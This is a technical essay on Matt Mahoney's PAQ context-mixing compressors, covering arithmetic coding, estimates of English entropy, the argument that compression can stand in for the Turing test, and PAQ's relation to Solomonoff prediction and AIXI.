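# Context mixing, Mahoney's PAQ compressors and the argument that compression measures intelligence

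## Prediction, code length and Mahoney's Turing test argument

PAQ is a series of lossless data compressors, programs that shrink a file so that a matching decompressor can restore it exactly. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist whose early papers came from the Florida Institute of Technology, began the series in 2002. A PAQ program predicts a file one bit at a time by combining the probabilities from many small statistical models, a method called context mixing. Other programmers have built on the code, and descendants of PAQ have won most awards of the Hutter Prize, a cash prize that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. In 1999, Mahoney argued that compressing English as well as possible takes the same knowledge of language and the world that people use in conversation. On this argument, compression could stand in for the Turing test, Alan Turing's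 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its typed answers from a person's.

### From predictions to a smaller file

The argument depends on code length. If a model gives an event probability p, recording that the event happened takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and about 10 bits for 1/1000. For example, if the letter after "roses are r" is "e", recording it takes 0.15 bits under a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits under a model that gave it 0.1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gave each letter in turn, so the text's code length is the sum of the code lengths of its letters.

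Arithmetic coding turns these predictions into a file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, and keeps only the part assigned to the symbol that occurs. It then divides that part in the same way for the next symbol, and continues to the end of the message. For example, if the message is 1, 0, 1 and the model always gives 1 a probability of 3/4, the coder can assign the lower quarter of every interval to 0 and the rest to 1. The first 1 leaves the interval from 0.25 to 1, the 0 leaves 0.25 to 0.4375, and the last 1 leaves 0.296875 to 0.4375. Any number in that final interval identifies the message. The shortest in binary is 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal, so the file is 011. The decompressor runs the same model, finds that 0.375 falls in the part assigned to 1, writes a 1, narrows the interval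 to that part, and repeats until it has all three bits.

The final interval is as wide as the product of the probabilities, here about 0.14, and a narrower interval takes more digits to specify. The code length is 2.83 bits and the file has 3, so nothing was saved on such a short message. On a long message in which three bits out of four really are 1s, the same model would need about 0.81 bits per input bit. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, puts the excess over the code length at no more than one bit for a whole string. Coding is therefore a solved problem, and a compressor that makes smaller files does so because it predicts better.

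### How predictable English is

No model can reduce the average code length of English below the entropy of the language, the uncertainty that remains for a predictor who knows the true probabilities. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the entropy can only be estimated. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the classic estimate in 1951. He had people guess each character of a text until they got it right, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If p_k is the share of characters that took k guesses, the entropy is at most −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, because an exact copy of the guesser could rebuild the text from the guess counts alone. Shannon also derived a lower bound, Σ k(p_k − p_{k+1}) log₂ k. His range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character (bpc). The lower figure is less reliable because, as Liu (2024) notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, its formula holds only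 if the subject guesses in the best possible order and the language follows a simple statistical model.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had subjects bet on the next character instead of guessing it. The subjects divided a bankroll among the 27 possible characters, and the correct one paid back 27 times its stake. Betting equally on every character leaves the bankroll unchanged, so any growth measures knowledge of English. Cover and King found an entropy of at most 1.3 bpc, which corresponds to a bankroll that grows about elevenfold with every character. Mahoney considers this estimate too high because people overrate unlikely events and bet too much on them. He settled on about 1 bpc from his own simulations of Shannon's game, plus roughly 0.25 bpc for capitals and punctuation.

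Researchers can now play the game with large language models, which give a full set of probabilities at each step. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (*Large language models and the entropy of English*, 2025) ran four models over web text. With 100 characters of context, the code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They were still falling slowly near 10,000 characters, although Shannon had thought the curve flattened at about 100. Poetry needed more bits per character and did seem to level off. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to measure 925 stories from Reddit and got the equivalent of 3.7 bits per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. At their 3 to 4 characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bpc.

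These measurements are also upper bounds, since a better model could achieve a lower figure. The floor itself can only be estimated by extrapolation. Liu converts the limit implied by the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a 2022 formula for how prediction improves with model size and training data, to 0.54 bpc. So the floor could plausibly be near 1 bpc or near half that.

### The argument from dialogue

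Mahoney's case starts from an idealised Turing test. Let P(s) be the probability that a string s occurs in human conversation, where s may be a whole dialogue. Assume that the human contestant and the judge share the same P, and that the judge can tell when an answer is improbable under it. Now give a machine the ability to compute P for every string. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can calculate

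P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and draw its answer from that distribution. If one dialogue in a million opens with a given question, and six in ten million open with that question followed by "red", the machine says "red" 60% of the time, as people do. Its answers have the same distribution as the human's, so the judge has nothing to go on. An ideal text compressor would contain exactly this P. Mahoney adds that dropping either assumption only helps the machine: if people differ, the judge must put up with some variation, and a judge who overlooks improbable answers lets mistakes through.

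Mahoney's main theoretical point in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) is that passing the Turing test is easier than compressing perfectly. L is the distribution of the human's answers, M is the distribution of the machine's answers, and J is the distribution the judge expects. The judge picks whichever contestant is less surprising on average, so the machine wins when its cross-entropy, −Σ M(x) log J(x), is below the human's, −Σ L(x) log J(x).

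Suppose people answer some question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the judge knows these probabilities. An A surprises the judge by 0.51 bits and a B by 1.74, so the human averages 0.88 bits per answer. A machine that always says A averages 0.51, so it wins despite having a wrong model of people. A compressor that gave B a probability of zero could not encode B at all. If it gave B 1%, human answers would take an average of 2.0 bits each instead of 0.88. Average code length is shortest only when M equals L, which is why Mahoney thought compression was the better test.

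The result depends on how the judge decides. This judge has a model of people but none of machines. Liu's judge has both and compares each token's probability under the two models. For Liu's judge, each A from the machine that always says A shifts the evidence 0.51 bits towards "machine", and after seven in a row, if the questions are independent, the odds are better than ten to one. The 1999 argument therefore shows that one natural way of judging favours a machine that exaggerates what people typically do, though a judge who has studied the machine can do better.

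### Seven compressors and two novels

The 1999 paper also describes an experiment in which Mahoney reduced *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* to Shannon's 27 characters and compressed them with seven programs. From worst to best, these were compress, pkzip, gzip, ha, szip, boa and rkive. Rkive reached 1.86 bpc on *Alice* and 1.94 on the Hardy, so even its better result was 43% above the 1.3 bpc that human predictors had achieved.

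Mahoney then damaged the texts by swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. These swaps are reversible and leave the file's size and information content unchanged, so a program that ignores spelling, word order or phrase order should compress the text equally well before and after. The swaps worsened compression more for the better compressors, and Mahoney concluded that these programs make greater use of the syntactic and semantic constraints of English.

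That is partly fair, but a program can compress text less well when words are swapped even if it doesn't model grammar. It only needs statistics that span a word boundary. Mahoney wrote ten years later that the common general-purpose compressors modelled nothing beyond the level of words. The experiment supports the modest claim that, among these programs, better compression went with capturing more of the structure of English.

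### Objections

Mahoney answers the objection that people understand language very well but cannot compress text by dividing compression into modelling, which is hard, and coding, which is easy. He argues that people are good at modelling, since they can tell at once that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". But they cannot turn those judgements into a code, because the decompressor has to reproduce every probability exactly. No two people agree on all the probabilities, one person's estimates change over time, and neurons are noisy. A computer can repeat its own calculation exactly. Mahoney's answer seems right, and Shannon's experiment already relied on separating modelling from coding, since it derives a code length from people's guesses without asking them to write any code.

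Mahoney's argument concerns a machine that knows the true probability P of every dialogue. It doesn't establish how much more ability a 1% smaller file indicates in an imperfect compressor. The file in his benchmark is also an encyclopedia, with markup and user IDs that no conversation would contain.

Liu relates a model's code length to how long a machine can avoid detection. For a judge who knows both distributions, the average evidence per token equals the model's excess code length, which is the gap between its code length on human text and the entropy of that text. Halving the gap therefore doubles the time before detection. But the entropy is unknown, so the effect of a given improvement is uncertain. If a model improves by 1%, from 0.900 to 0.891 bpc, the time before detection grows by about 10% if the entropy is 0.8 bpc, but only about 2% if it is 0.5. Liu also estimates, from an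 online game in which people had two minutes to spot a chatbot, that human judges gather evidence 5 to 14 times more slowly than a perfect judge would.

Mahoney wrote that it "is not known" whether the benchmark will lead to AI. He believed that a program that predicted the text as well as people do would solve the problem of building a language model, but he treated making such a model useful as a separate task.

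### Machines that pass

In the same essay, Mahoney wrote that no machine passes the Turing test, which is no longer true. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated in 2025, reports 1,023 games in which interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With a plain prompt that only explained the game and the goal of convincing the interrogator, the figure was 36%. For ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23%. In a replication with 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt 59% of the time.

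A perfect copy of human conversation would score 50%. At 73%, the machine differs detectably from people, and interrogators mistake the difference for a sign of being human, which is the case Mahoney described in 1999. Jones and Bergen similarly conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They do not think that needing a persona prompt invalidates the pass, since every system needs some instructions and further training could build in the same behaviour.

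Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reduced the experimenters' role by asking the model to write its own prompt. They ran the test in Finnish, expecting ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, and the model had the advantage of matching its answers to the length of the human's. In 23 rounds the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but they were right in only 2 of them.

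Software is better than people at telling AI text from human text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), classifiers were still right 75 to 85% of the time on text from the most human-like models, and giving the models persona descriptions hardly changed that.

Prediction deserves a good deal of the credit for all this. Language models spend the first and largest stage of their training minimising code length on text, and in 2009 Mahoney still called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. But the further training that turns these models into assistants makes them worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured the code length of human responses in hundreds of psychology experiments with over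 200,000 participants. Models with only the first stage of training predicted these responses better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap grew from one generation to the next, even as the first-stage models improved.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this with algebra close to Mahoney's. Training on human preferences multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with how much people like it. If a model starts with the true human distribution, this reweighting moves it away from that distribution unless people like all answers equally. If A's odds rise fourfold in the earlier example, 70/30 becomes about 90/10, and human answers take an average of 1.11 bits each to encode instead of 0.88.

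Models can also be trained directly to pass a Turing test. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compared a model trained to convince a judge that its Reddit replies were human with one trained to assign higher probability to real replies. A language model scored the first model's replies as more human, but the advantage was less clear with human judges.

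## How PAQ predicts and codes each bit

The ideal compressor in Mahoney's argument would contain the true probability of every string. PAQ roughly approximates these probabilities as it reads a file, using records of what followed similar passages earlier in that file. It predicts individual bits because a bit has only two possible values, so each model's prediction is a single number. This makes it easy to combine models of very different kinds.

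### One bit from start to finish

Mahoney (2002), in *The PAQ1 Data Compression Program*, explains the first version with a text that contains "can" three times and then "cat" twice. Suppose the program has coded everything through the "ca" of the second "cat". In ASCII, the standard code for characters, n is 01101110 and t is 01110100. The two codes first differ at the fourth bit, which is 0 for n and 1 for t.

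To predict the fourth bit, the program uses several contexts. One is the last two characters plus the three bits already coded, "ca" and 011. Another is only "a" and 011. Each context leads to a table entry that summarizes the bits that followed that context before, and each model turns its summary into a probability that the next bit is 1. A mixer combines these probabilities, and a last stage corrects the result based on past errors. The arithmetic coder uses the corrected probability to code the actual bit. After coding the bit, the program adds it to the record of every context it used, adjusts the mixer's weights and the correction tables, and moves on to the next bit.

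The decompressor starts with the same empty tables and initial weights as the compressor, so it makes the same first prediction. It uses that prediction to decode the first bit, then makes the same update, so its second prediction also matches. Because the decompressor learns the weights and tables as it decodes, which is called online learning, the compressed file doesn't have to contain them.

PAQ uses integer arithmetic and a fixed seed for its pseudo-random choices so that the compressor and decompressor agree exactly. Any change to a model makes old files unreadable, and according to Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* (2010), none of the hundreds of PAQ versions can read another's files. In 2009 Mahoney published ZPAQ, a format that stores a description of the decompression algorithm in the archive, so one decoder can read files from many compressors.

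### What the models use as context

Mahoney, Osnach and colleagues (2008) list the contexts in the comments at the top of the source code for *paq8p file compressor/archiver*. The general contexts are the last one, two, three and so on up to about 16 characters, and most of the compression comes from lengths up to about six. For text, the program also uses words in lower case, such as the current partial word together with the word before it. Gapped contexts, which skip some of the recent bytes or words, are useful in binary data, where a byte three places back may be informative and the ones in between may be noise. In tables and databases, the program finds the row length and uses the entry directly above as context.

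A match model handles long repeats by finding where a long stretch of recent text last occurred and predicting the bit that came next there. In ZPAQ, a match of L bytes gives that bit a probability of 1 − 1/(8L), which is 0.984 for 8 bytes and 0.996 for 32. Indirect contexts are also used, and they base predictions on what followed earlier occurrences of the most recent character. In the text "AB...AC...AB...AC...AB...A", B and C have alternated after A, so an indirect context predicts C.

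Some models apply only to certain file types. The image models use neighbouring pixels, including those in the row above. JPEG images are already compressed, so the program partly undoes that compression to get better contexts. For PC machine code, it picks out the parts of earlier instructions that determine how to read the next one.

The 2002 paper measured what several of these contributed on the Calgary corpus, a standard test set of 14 files (books, articles, program code, a scanned page and seismic data) totaling 3,141,622 bytes. Character contexts alone reduced it to 751,734 bytes. Adding the match model brought this to 731,637, then the word model to 723,092, and the model for fixed-length records to 716,704. Simple character statistics therefore accounted for most of the compression, and the other three models together reduced the size by a further 4.7%.

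Later versions have far more inputs. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, Knoll and de Freitas (2011) worked out the design of the 2007 version, paq8l, from its source code and counted 552 predictions per bit. PAQ8 usually derives several predictions from each context, so there are fewer distinct contexts than predictions.

### Bit histories

In the can/cat example, the bits that followed "ca" and 011 were 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four count equally, the probability of another 1 is 1/4 and coding it takes 2 bits. Weighting each bit by the inverse of its age (1 for the latest, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4) raises the probability to 0.48 and reduces the code length to about 1.1 bits.

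PAQ1 uses a compromise that needs only two counts. When a bit arrives, the program adds 1 to that bit's count. If the opposite bit's count is above 2, the program halves it, adds 1 and drops any fraction. After 0001 the counts are two 0s and one 1, so this context by itself gives a 1 a probability of 1/3. The effect is larger after long runs. After ten 0s followed by five 1s, counting every bit equally gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, but this rule gives 5/7.

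Recent evidence deserves more weight because words and phrases cluster. Mahoney sampled pairs of five-character strings from *Far from the Madding Crowd* and found that they matched 0.037% of the time when about 100 characters apart and 0.021% when 10,000 apart. On data without such clustering, the rule worsens compression because it discards useful evidence. For example, PAQ1 expands random data by about 6.6%.

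From PAQ6 on, the program learns how much recency matters. One table maps each context to a bit history, a one-byte code for roughly how many 0s and 1s followed it and which came last. A second table maps each history to a probability, which the program adjusts according to the bits that follow that history. If a 1 after a long run of 0s usually signals a lasting change in a file, the program raises the probability of another 1 after that history. With three-character contexts, the two-table method compressed the Calgary corpus to 964,942 bytes, compared with 1,017,354 for a direct table of probabilities. On a million digits of π, where recency is irrelevant, it did 2.6% worse.

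### PPM and the longest match

Using a single context length is limiting because longer contexts are more specific, but many have not appeared before and so provide no statistics. In the same test, contexts of five characters did worse than contexts of three.

The best compressors before PAQ dealt with this using prediction by partial matching (PPM), a method from 1984. PPM finds the longest context that has occurred before and assigns each character a probability in proportion to how often it followed that context. It reserves some probability for an "escape", which means that the next character is something else, in which case it falls back to a shorter context. Knoll and de Freitas illustrate this with the string "abracadabra" and contexts of at most two characters. The last two characters, "ra", have occurred once before, followed by c, so PPM gives c a probability of 1/2 and the escape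 1/2. After an escape, PPM uses the context "a", which gives b a probability of 2/7, or 1/7 overall. The letter a has been followed by b twice and by c only once, but PPM makes c more than three times as likely as b because c followed the single earlier "ra".

That often works, since long matches rarely happen by chance. But PPM has no way to combine evidence from contexts that aren't nested inside each other, such as the previous word and the pixel above. Its basic rule also works badly on single bits. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (Mahoney, 2000), choosing the longest of four contexts gave 3.80 bits per character at best on *Alice in Wonderland*, averaging the four predictions gave 3.12, and a small neural network with similar contexts gave 2.30. This comparison puts PPM at a disadvantage, because PPM normally predicts whole characters. A PPM program that does so reached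 2.06 on the same book.

It is fairer to compare finished programs. Across the Calgary files, Knoll and de Freitas report an average of 2.04 bits per byte for one of the best PPM compressors and 1.73 for paq8l. Paq8l's output was only 6% smaller for the novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* (2.01 against 2.14), but half the size for the scanned page (0.35 against 0.70). PAQ's advantage was largest on data where the preceding few bytes predict the next one poorly.

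### From adding counts to logistic mixing

Probability theory doesn't determine how to combine two predictions. If a bit is usually 1 in context A and usually 1 in context B, it could still always be 0 when A and B occur together. So a compressor needs a rule that works well in practice, and PAQ has used three such rules.

PAQ1 to PAQ3 added up counts with fixed weights. If model i has seen n0_i zeros and n1_i ones and has weight w_i, then

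S0 = Σ w_i n0_i, S1 = Σ w_i n1_i, p = S1 / (S0 + S1)

plus a small constant that keeps p away from 0 and 1. The weights grow with the square of the context length, so "ca" has a weight of 9 and "a" has 4. Suppose "ca" has two 0s and one 1, as before, and "a" has one 0 and eight 1s. Then S0 is 22, S1 is 41, and p is 0.65. Mahoney chose the squares mainly because they gave the best compression on most files.

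PAQ4 to PAQ6 kept the sums but learned the weights. After each bit, the program shifts every weight in the direction that would have shortened the code. Mahoney (2005), in *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression*, gives the formula, in which n_i is n0_i + n1_i, S is S0 + S1, and y is the bit that occurred:

w_i := max(0, w_i + (y − p)(S n1_i − S1 n_i) / (S0 S1))

If the bit in the example is a 1, the weight of "ca" falls by 0.023 and the weight of "a", which had predicted a 1 more strongly, rises by 0.052.

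Both rules take a weighted average, so the result can never be more confident than the most confident model. Often it should be. If two models have independent reasons to expect a 1, the combined case is stronger than either alone. PAQ7, a complete rewrite that Mahoney released in December 2005, introduced logistic mixing:

p = squash(Σ w_i stretch(p_i))

Here stretch(p) = ln(p/(1−p)) converts a probability to log-odds, and squash(x) = 1/(1+e^−x) converts log-odds back to a probability. This scale gives extra influence to predictions near 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31.

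If two models predict that the next bit is 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, their log-odds are 2.197 and 0.405. With both weights at 0.5, the weighted sum is 1.301 and the mixed probability is 0.786, a little above the plain average of 0.75. With both weights at 1, the sum is 2.603 and the mixed probability is 0.931, which is higher than either model's prediction.

If both weights are 1, the mixer multiplies the two models' odds, so 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 become 13.5 to 1. This is correct if the models draw on independent evidence and the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 beforehand. If the second model is a copy of the first, the weights should add up to 1, because the copy adds no new evidence. Real models overlap to some degree, and the right weights depend on how much. Weights can be negative, which lets the mixer subtract evidence that several models share.

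### How the weights learn

The update follows from minimising code length. Write s_i for stretch(p_i) and y for the bit that occurred. The cost of coding the bit, in natural units, is

C = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of C with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)). The derivative of p with respect to the weighted sum is p(1 − p), and the derivative of that sum with respect to w_i is s_i. When these three are multiplied, p(1 − p) cancels and leaves (p − y)s_i. A step that reduces the cost is therefore

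w_i := w_i + rate × stretch(p_i) × (y − p)

Each weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the model's input and the prediction error. Knoll and de Freitas point out that this is online logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

When the mix is 0.931 and both weights are 1, coding a 1 takes 0.10 bits and coding a 0 takes 3.86 bits. With a learning rate of 0.1, a 1 raises the weights by only 0.015 and 0.003, because the error is 0.069. A 0 lowers them by 0.205 and 0.038. The first model's weight falls more because that model gave the wrong bit a higher probability. If the same two predictions came up again after the 0, the mix would be 0.895. Typical learning rates in PAQ are nearer 0.01, so a single badly predicted bit changes the weights less.

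The cancellation matters most when the program gives a high probability to the wrong bit. Neural networks of the time usually minimised squared error, which leaves the factor p(1 − p) in the update. At a prediction of 0.999 this factor is about 0.001, so such a network would hardly learn from a mistake that adds about 10 bits to the compressed file.

Mahoney's 2000 neural network compressor already used the same squashing function and a similar update, but its inputs only recorded which contexts were present. PAQ1 dropped the network because counts alone gave good predictions. PAQ7 restored it, with the models' predictions as inputs.

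### Several sets of weights

The best weights change from bit to bit. A match model should get a high weight after a match of 200 characters and a low one after a match of eight. PAQ therefore keeps many sets of weights and uses a small context to choose among them.

The paq8l program has 3,080 sets of 552 weights, about 1.7 million weights in all, arranged in seven groups. For every bit, it chooses one set from each group. In four groups the choice depends on one of the last four bytes, in one on the length of the longest match, and in the other two on combinations of recent data. The program uses and updates only those seven sets, or 3,864 weights, which keeps the computation manageable. The seven sets give seven probabilities, and a second mixer combines them into one. Each mixer learns separately to shorten its own code length, so errors don't pass back through the layers as they do in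 an ordinary neural network.

In the second mixer, Knoll and de Freitas tried a more elaborate update rule that also tracks the uncertainty of each weight. The average on the Calgary files fell by only 0.2%, from 1.727 to 1.723 bits per byte, so the simple rule leaves little room for improvement, at least in this small last mixer.

### The last correction

The mixer may still make consistent errors. For example, when it gives a probability of 0.9 after a certain character, the bit may turn out to be 1 only 85% of the time. Secondary symbol estimation (SSE), also called an adaptive probability map (APM), corrects this with a table. The row depends on a small context and the column on the mixer's probability, divided into about 32 steps. The table initially returns the probability it receives. After each bit, the program moves the nearest entries slightly towards the bit that occurred, so in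 this example the entry for 0.9 drifts towards 0.85. The 2008 version has two such stages and averages the outputs of several tables with different contexts.

Serge Osnach added SSE in PAQ2, which reduced the Calgary corpus by 2.0%, from 716,704 to 702,382 bytes. PAQ2 still had fixed weights, which left more for SSE to correct than in later versions. In December 2025, Mahoney ran a small test with ZPAQ on 54,804 bytes of Wikipedia text in which a preprocessor had already replaced words with codes. Contexts of up to four characters, a match model and a mixer reduced it to 22,917 bytes in 46 milliseconds. SSE brought this to 22,895, and mixing SSE's input with its output brought it to 22,874, a total gain of 0.2%. On the original text, adding a word model saved 3.2%. The sample is tiny and gives a correction table little time to fill up, but it seems right that a new source of evidence usually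 helps more than further adjustment of the old ones.

A similar stage had more error to correct in a recent design outside the PAQ series. *Micro-Diffusion Compression* (Tacconelli, 2026) put it after a simpler set of models and saved 2.3 to 2.7%. Adding SSE as well made the results worse because both stages learned the same correction.

### Time and memory

The figures below are for the Calgary corpus and come from *Data Compression Explained*. Times are for a 2 GHz laptop processor. Those for versions before PAQ8L are projected from slower machines or earlier tests.

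| Version | Date | Main change | Bytes | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAQ1 | January 2002 | Added counts, fixed weights | 716,704 | 13 | 48 MB |
| PAQ2 | May 2003 | SSE | 702,382 | 18 | 48 MB |
| PAQ4 | November 2003 | Learned weights | 672,134 | 43 | 84 MB |
| PAQ6 | January 2004 | More models, new bit histories | 648,892 | 99 | 202 MB |
| PAQ7 | December 2005 | Logistic mixing, image models | 611,684 | 142 | 525 MB |
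| PAQ8L | March 2007 | More contexts | 595,586 | 368 | 435 MB |

Most releases changed several things at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of logistic mixing. The best comparison is with PAQAR, a 2004 offshoot of PAQ6 by Alexander Ratushnyak that kept the older mixing rule and added many more models and mixers. It reached 604,254 bytes in 408 seconds. PAQ7 came within about 1% of that size in roughly a third of the time.

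On the same computer, zip took 0.6 seconds and produced 1,020,831 bytes, and a good PPM program took 1.3 seconds and produced 754,243 bytes. PAQ8L was about 280 times slower than the PPM program, and its output was 21% smaller. Decompression is just as slow, because the decompressor has to repeat every prediction and update. At PAQ8L's speed, a gigabyte would take about 33 hours each way.

Further gains in compression have since required even more memory and time. paq8px (2026), the current version of a branch that Jan Ondrus started in 2009, needs between 558 MB and 29 GB of memory, depending on the setting. It compresses the Calgary files to 576,703 bytes in about five minutes on a modern computer. The largest setting, which also mixes in predictions from a recurrent neural network, takes about 15 minutes and makes the output another 0.8% smaller. Training the text models on an English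 dictionary beforehand reduces the total to 549,923 bytes, but the decompressor then needs the same dictionary, which isn't included in that total.

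## PAQ as an approximation of Solomonoff prediction

People often describe PAQ as a practical relative of Solomonoff prediction, because both predict one symbol at a time by combining many hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff developed his method from theory in the 1960s, asking how to predict data when all you know is that some program could have produced it. PAQ's programmers instead chose its models and mixing rules largely by testing them on files. PAQ also considers far fewer hypotheses and weights them by a different rule.

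### A mixture of all programs

Take a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation, and write its programs as strings of bits. Solomonoff gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the program's length in bits. The sum leaves out programs that merely add unread bits to a shorter one. The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance of producing p by coin flips, so every extra bit halves it. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

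Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, and the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities has K(μ) bits. The mixture includes that source with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

code length under M ≤ code length under μ + K(μ) + a constant.

This holds for every string, and therefore on average. If 1,000 bits describe the source, Solomonoff prediction wastes about 1,000 bits in total, whether the file is a kilobyte or a gigabyte. The constant depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a compiler that translates between them. A 100-kilobyte compiler is 0.01% of the size of a gigabyte file, but for a short string it can make up most of the total.

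The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. No algorithm can compute it in general, and Mahoney gives the standard proof. If a program could compute K, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. But that short program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Solomonoff's mixture has a similar problem, because no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print x. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards its true value, but nobody can tell how close the estimate is.

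### From prediction to action

In 2000 Hutter extended this predictor to an agent called AIXI. Each program now represents a possible environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its history. A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. For each plan, AIXI averages the total reward over the remaining programs, using their weights, and it takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

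In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that compression and utility maximisation are the key concepts, and that abilities such as creativity and language emerge from them. On this view, compression supplies the knowledge that planning needs. But code length counts all bits equally, while rewards may depend on very few of them. An agent may lose all its reward by relying on a model that mispredicts only whether a bridge will hold, even though that error adds almost nothing to the code length.

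Hutter's AIXI agent weighs all the programs consistent with the past, although Mahoney summarises Hutter's result as a proof that the best behaviour is to guess that the shortest such program controls the environment. The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose only two programs remain, of 20 and 22 bits, so their weights are 4 to 1. A risky action earns a reward of 0.6 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, and a safe action earns 0.5 under both. An agent that considers only the shortest program takes the risky action. AIXI values the risky action at 0.48 and chooses the safe one. AIXI's weights favour shorter programs by definition, so Hutter assumed Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are likelier, although Mahoney says he essentially proved it.

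The choice of programming language, or reference machine, adds at most a constant to a predictor's total loss, but it can make an agent behave badly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct languages that do this to AIXI. One of them gives high weight to environments that permanently stop all rewards once the agent departs from a chosen policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero, so it never learns whether departing would actually end the rewards. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore no evidence that it is a good agent.

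*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another example, in which the first bits of each program act as a mask that flips some of the agent's actions. All masks have equal weight, so every sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps has the same expected reward. An agent that maximizes reward over only those steps has no reason to prefer any action. Exploration can reduce such problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

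A compressor doesn't have to explore, because it sees the next bit of a file whatever it predicted. The evidence therefore eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and compressing a fixed file well doesn't test whether a program would choose informative actions.

### Bayesian weights and PAQ's weights

Both PAQ and Solomonoff's predictor are designed to achieve a short code length, but PAQ's hypotheses are a finite set of context models that programmers wrote by hand. PAQ has no prior over programs, and its weights come from gradient steps.

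Suppose a Bayesian mixture combines 16 models, each with a starting weight of 1/16. After every bit, the mixture multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The probability the mixture assigns to the whole file is the average of the 16 models' probabilities for it. That average is at least one sixteenth of the largest, so the mixture needs at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits more than the best model to encode the entire file. Solomonoff's guarantee is the same inequality with 2^(−|p|) in place of 1/16.

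But the probability a Bayesian mixture assigns to a whole file is a weighted average of its models' probabilities, so it can't compress the file better than its best model does. Suppose model A gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 throughout the first half of a million-bit file and 0.5 throughout the second half, and model B does the reverse. Each model compresses the file to about 576,000 bits, and so does their Bayesian mixture. Logistic mixing with both weights at 1 compresses it to about 152,000 bits, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and leaves the other model's prediction unchanged.

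Solomonoff's mixture avoids this limit because it also contains programs that switch between models or mix them. Since PAQ is one of those programs, Solomonoff's code length on any file is at most PAQ's plus the length of the PAQ program, up to a constant.

### What the theory guarantees for mixing

Mattern (2016), in *On Statistical Data Compression*, a doctoral thesis, gives PAQ's mixing rule a theoretical basis. If p_i is model i's prediction and w_i its weight, the thesis looks for the distribution q that minimises

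Σ w_i D(q‖p_i)

where D(q‖p_i) is the average number of extra bits needed when q is true and the coder uses p_i. The solution is a weighted geometric average of the predictions, rescaled to add up to 1. For single bits this is exactly PAQ's logistic mixing.

Mattern then compares the mixer with an ideal competitor that divides the file into s segments and uses the best single model in each. With m models, n symbols and a learning rate of 1/√t at step t, the mixer's code length exceeds the competitor's by at most

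(s + m log₂²(1/ε)) √n bits.

The proof assumes that every model gives every symbol a probability of at least ε, and that the weights are never negative and add up to 1. In the example with A and B, the competitor switches once and needs 152,000 bits. The bound adds about 24,000 bits, so even with these restricted weights the mixer needs at most about 176,000, compared with 576,000 for the Bayesian mixture.

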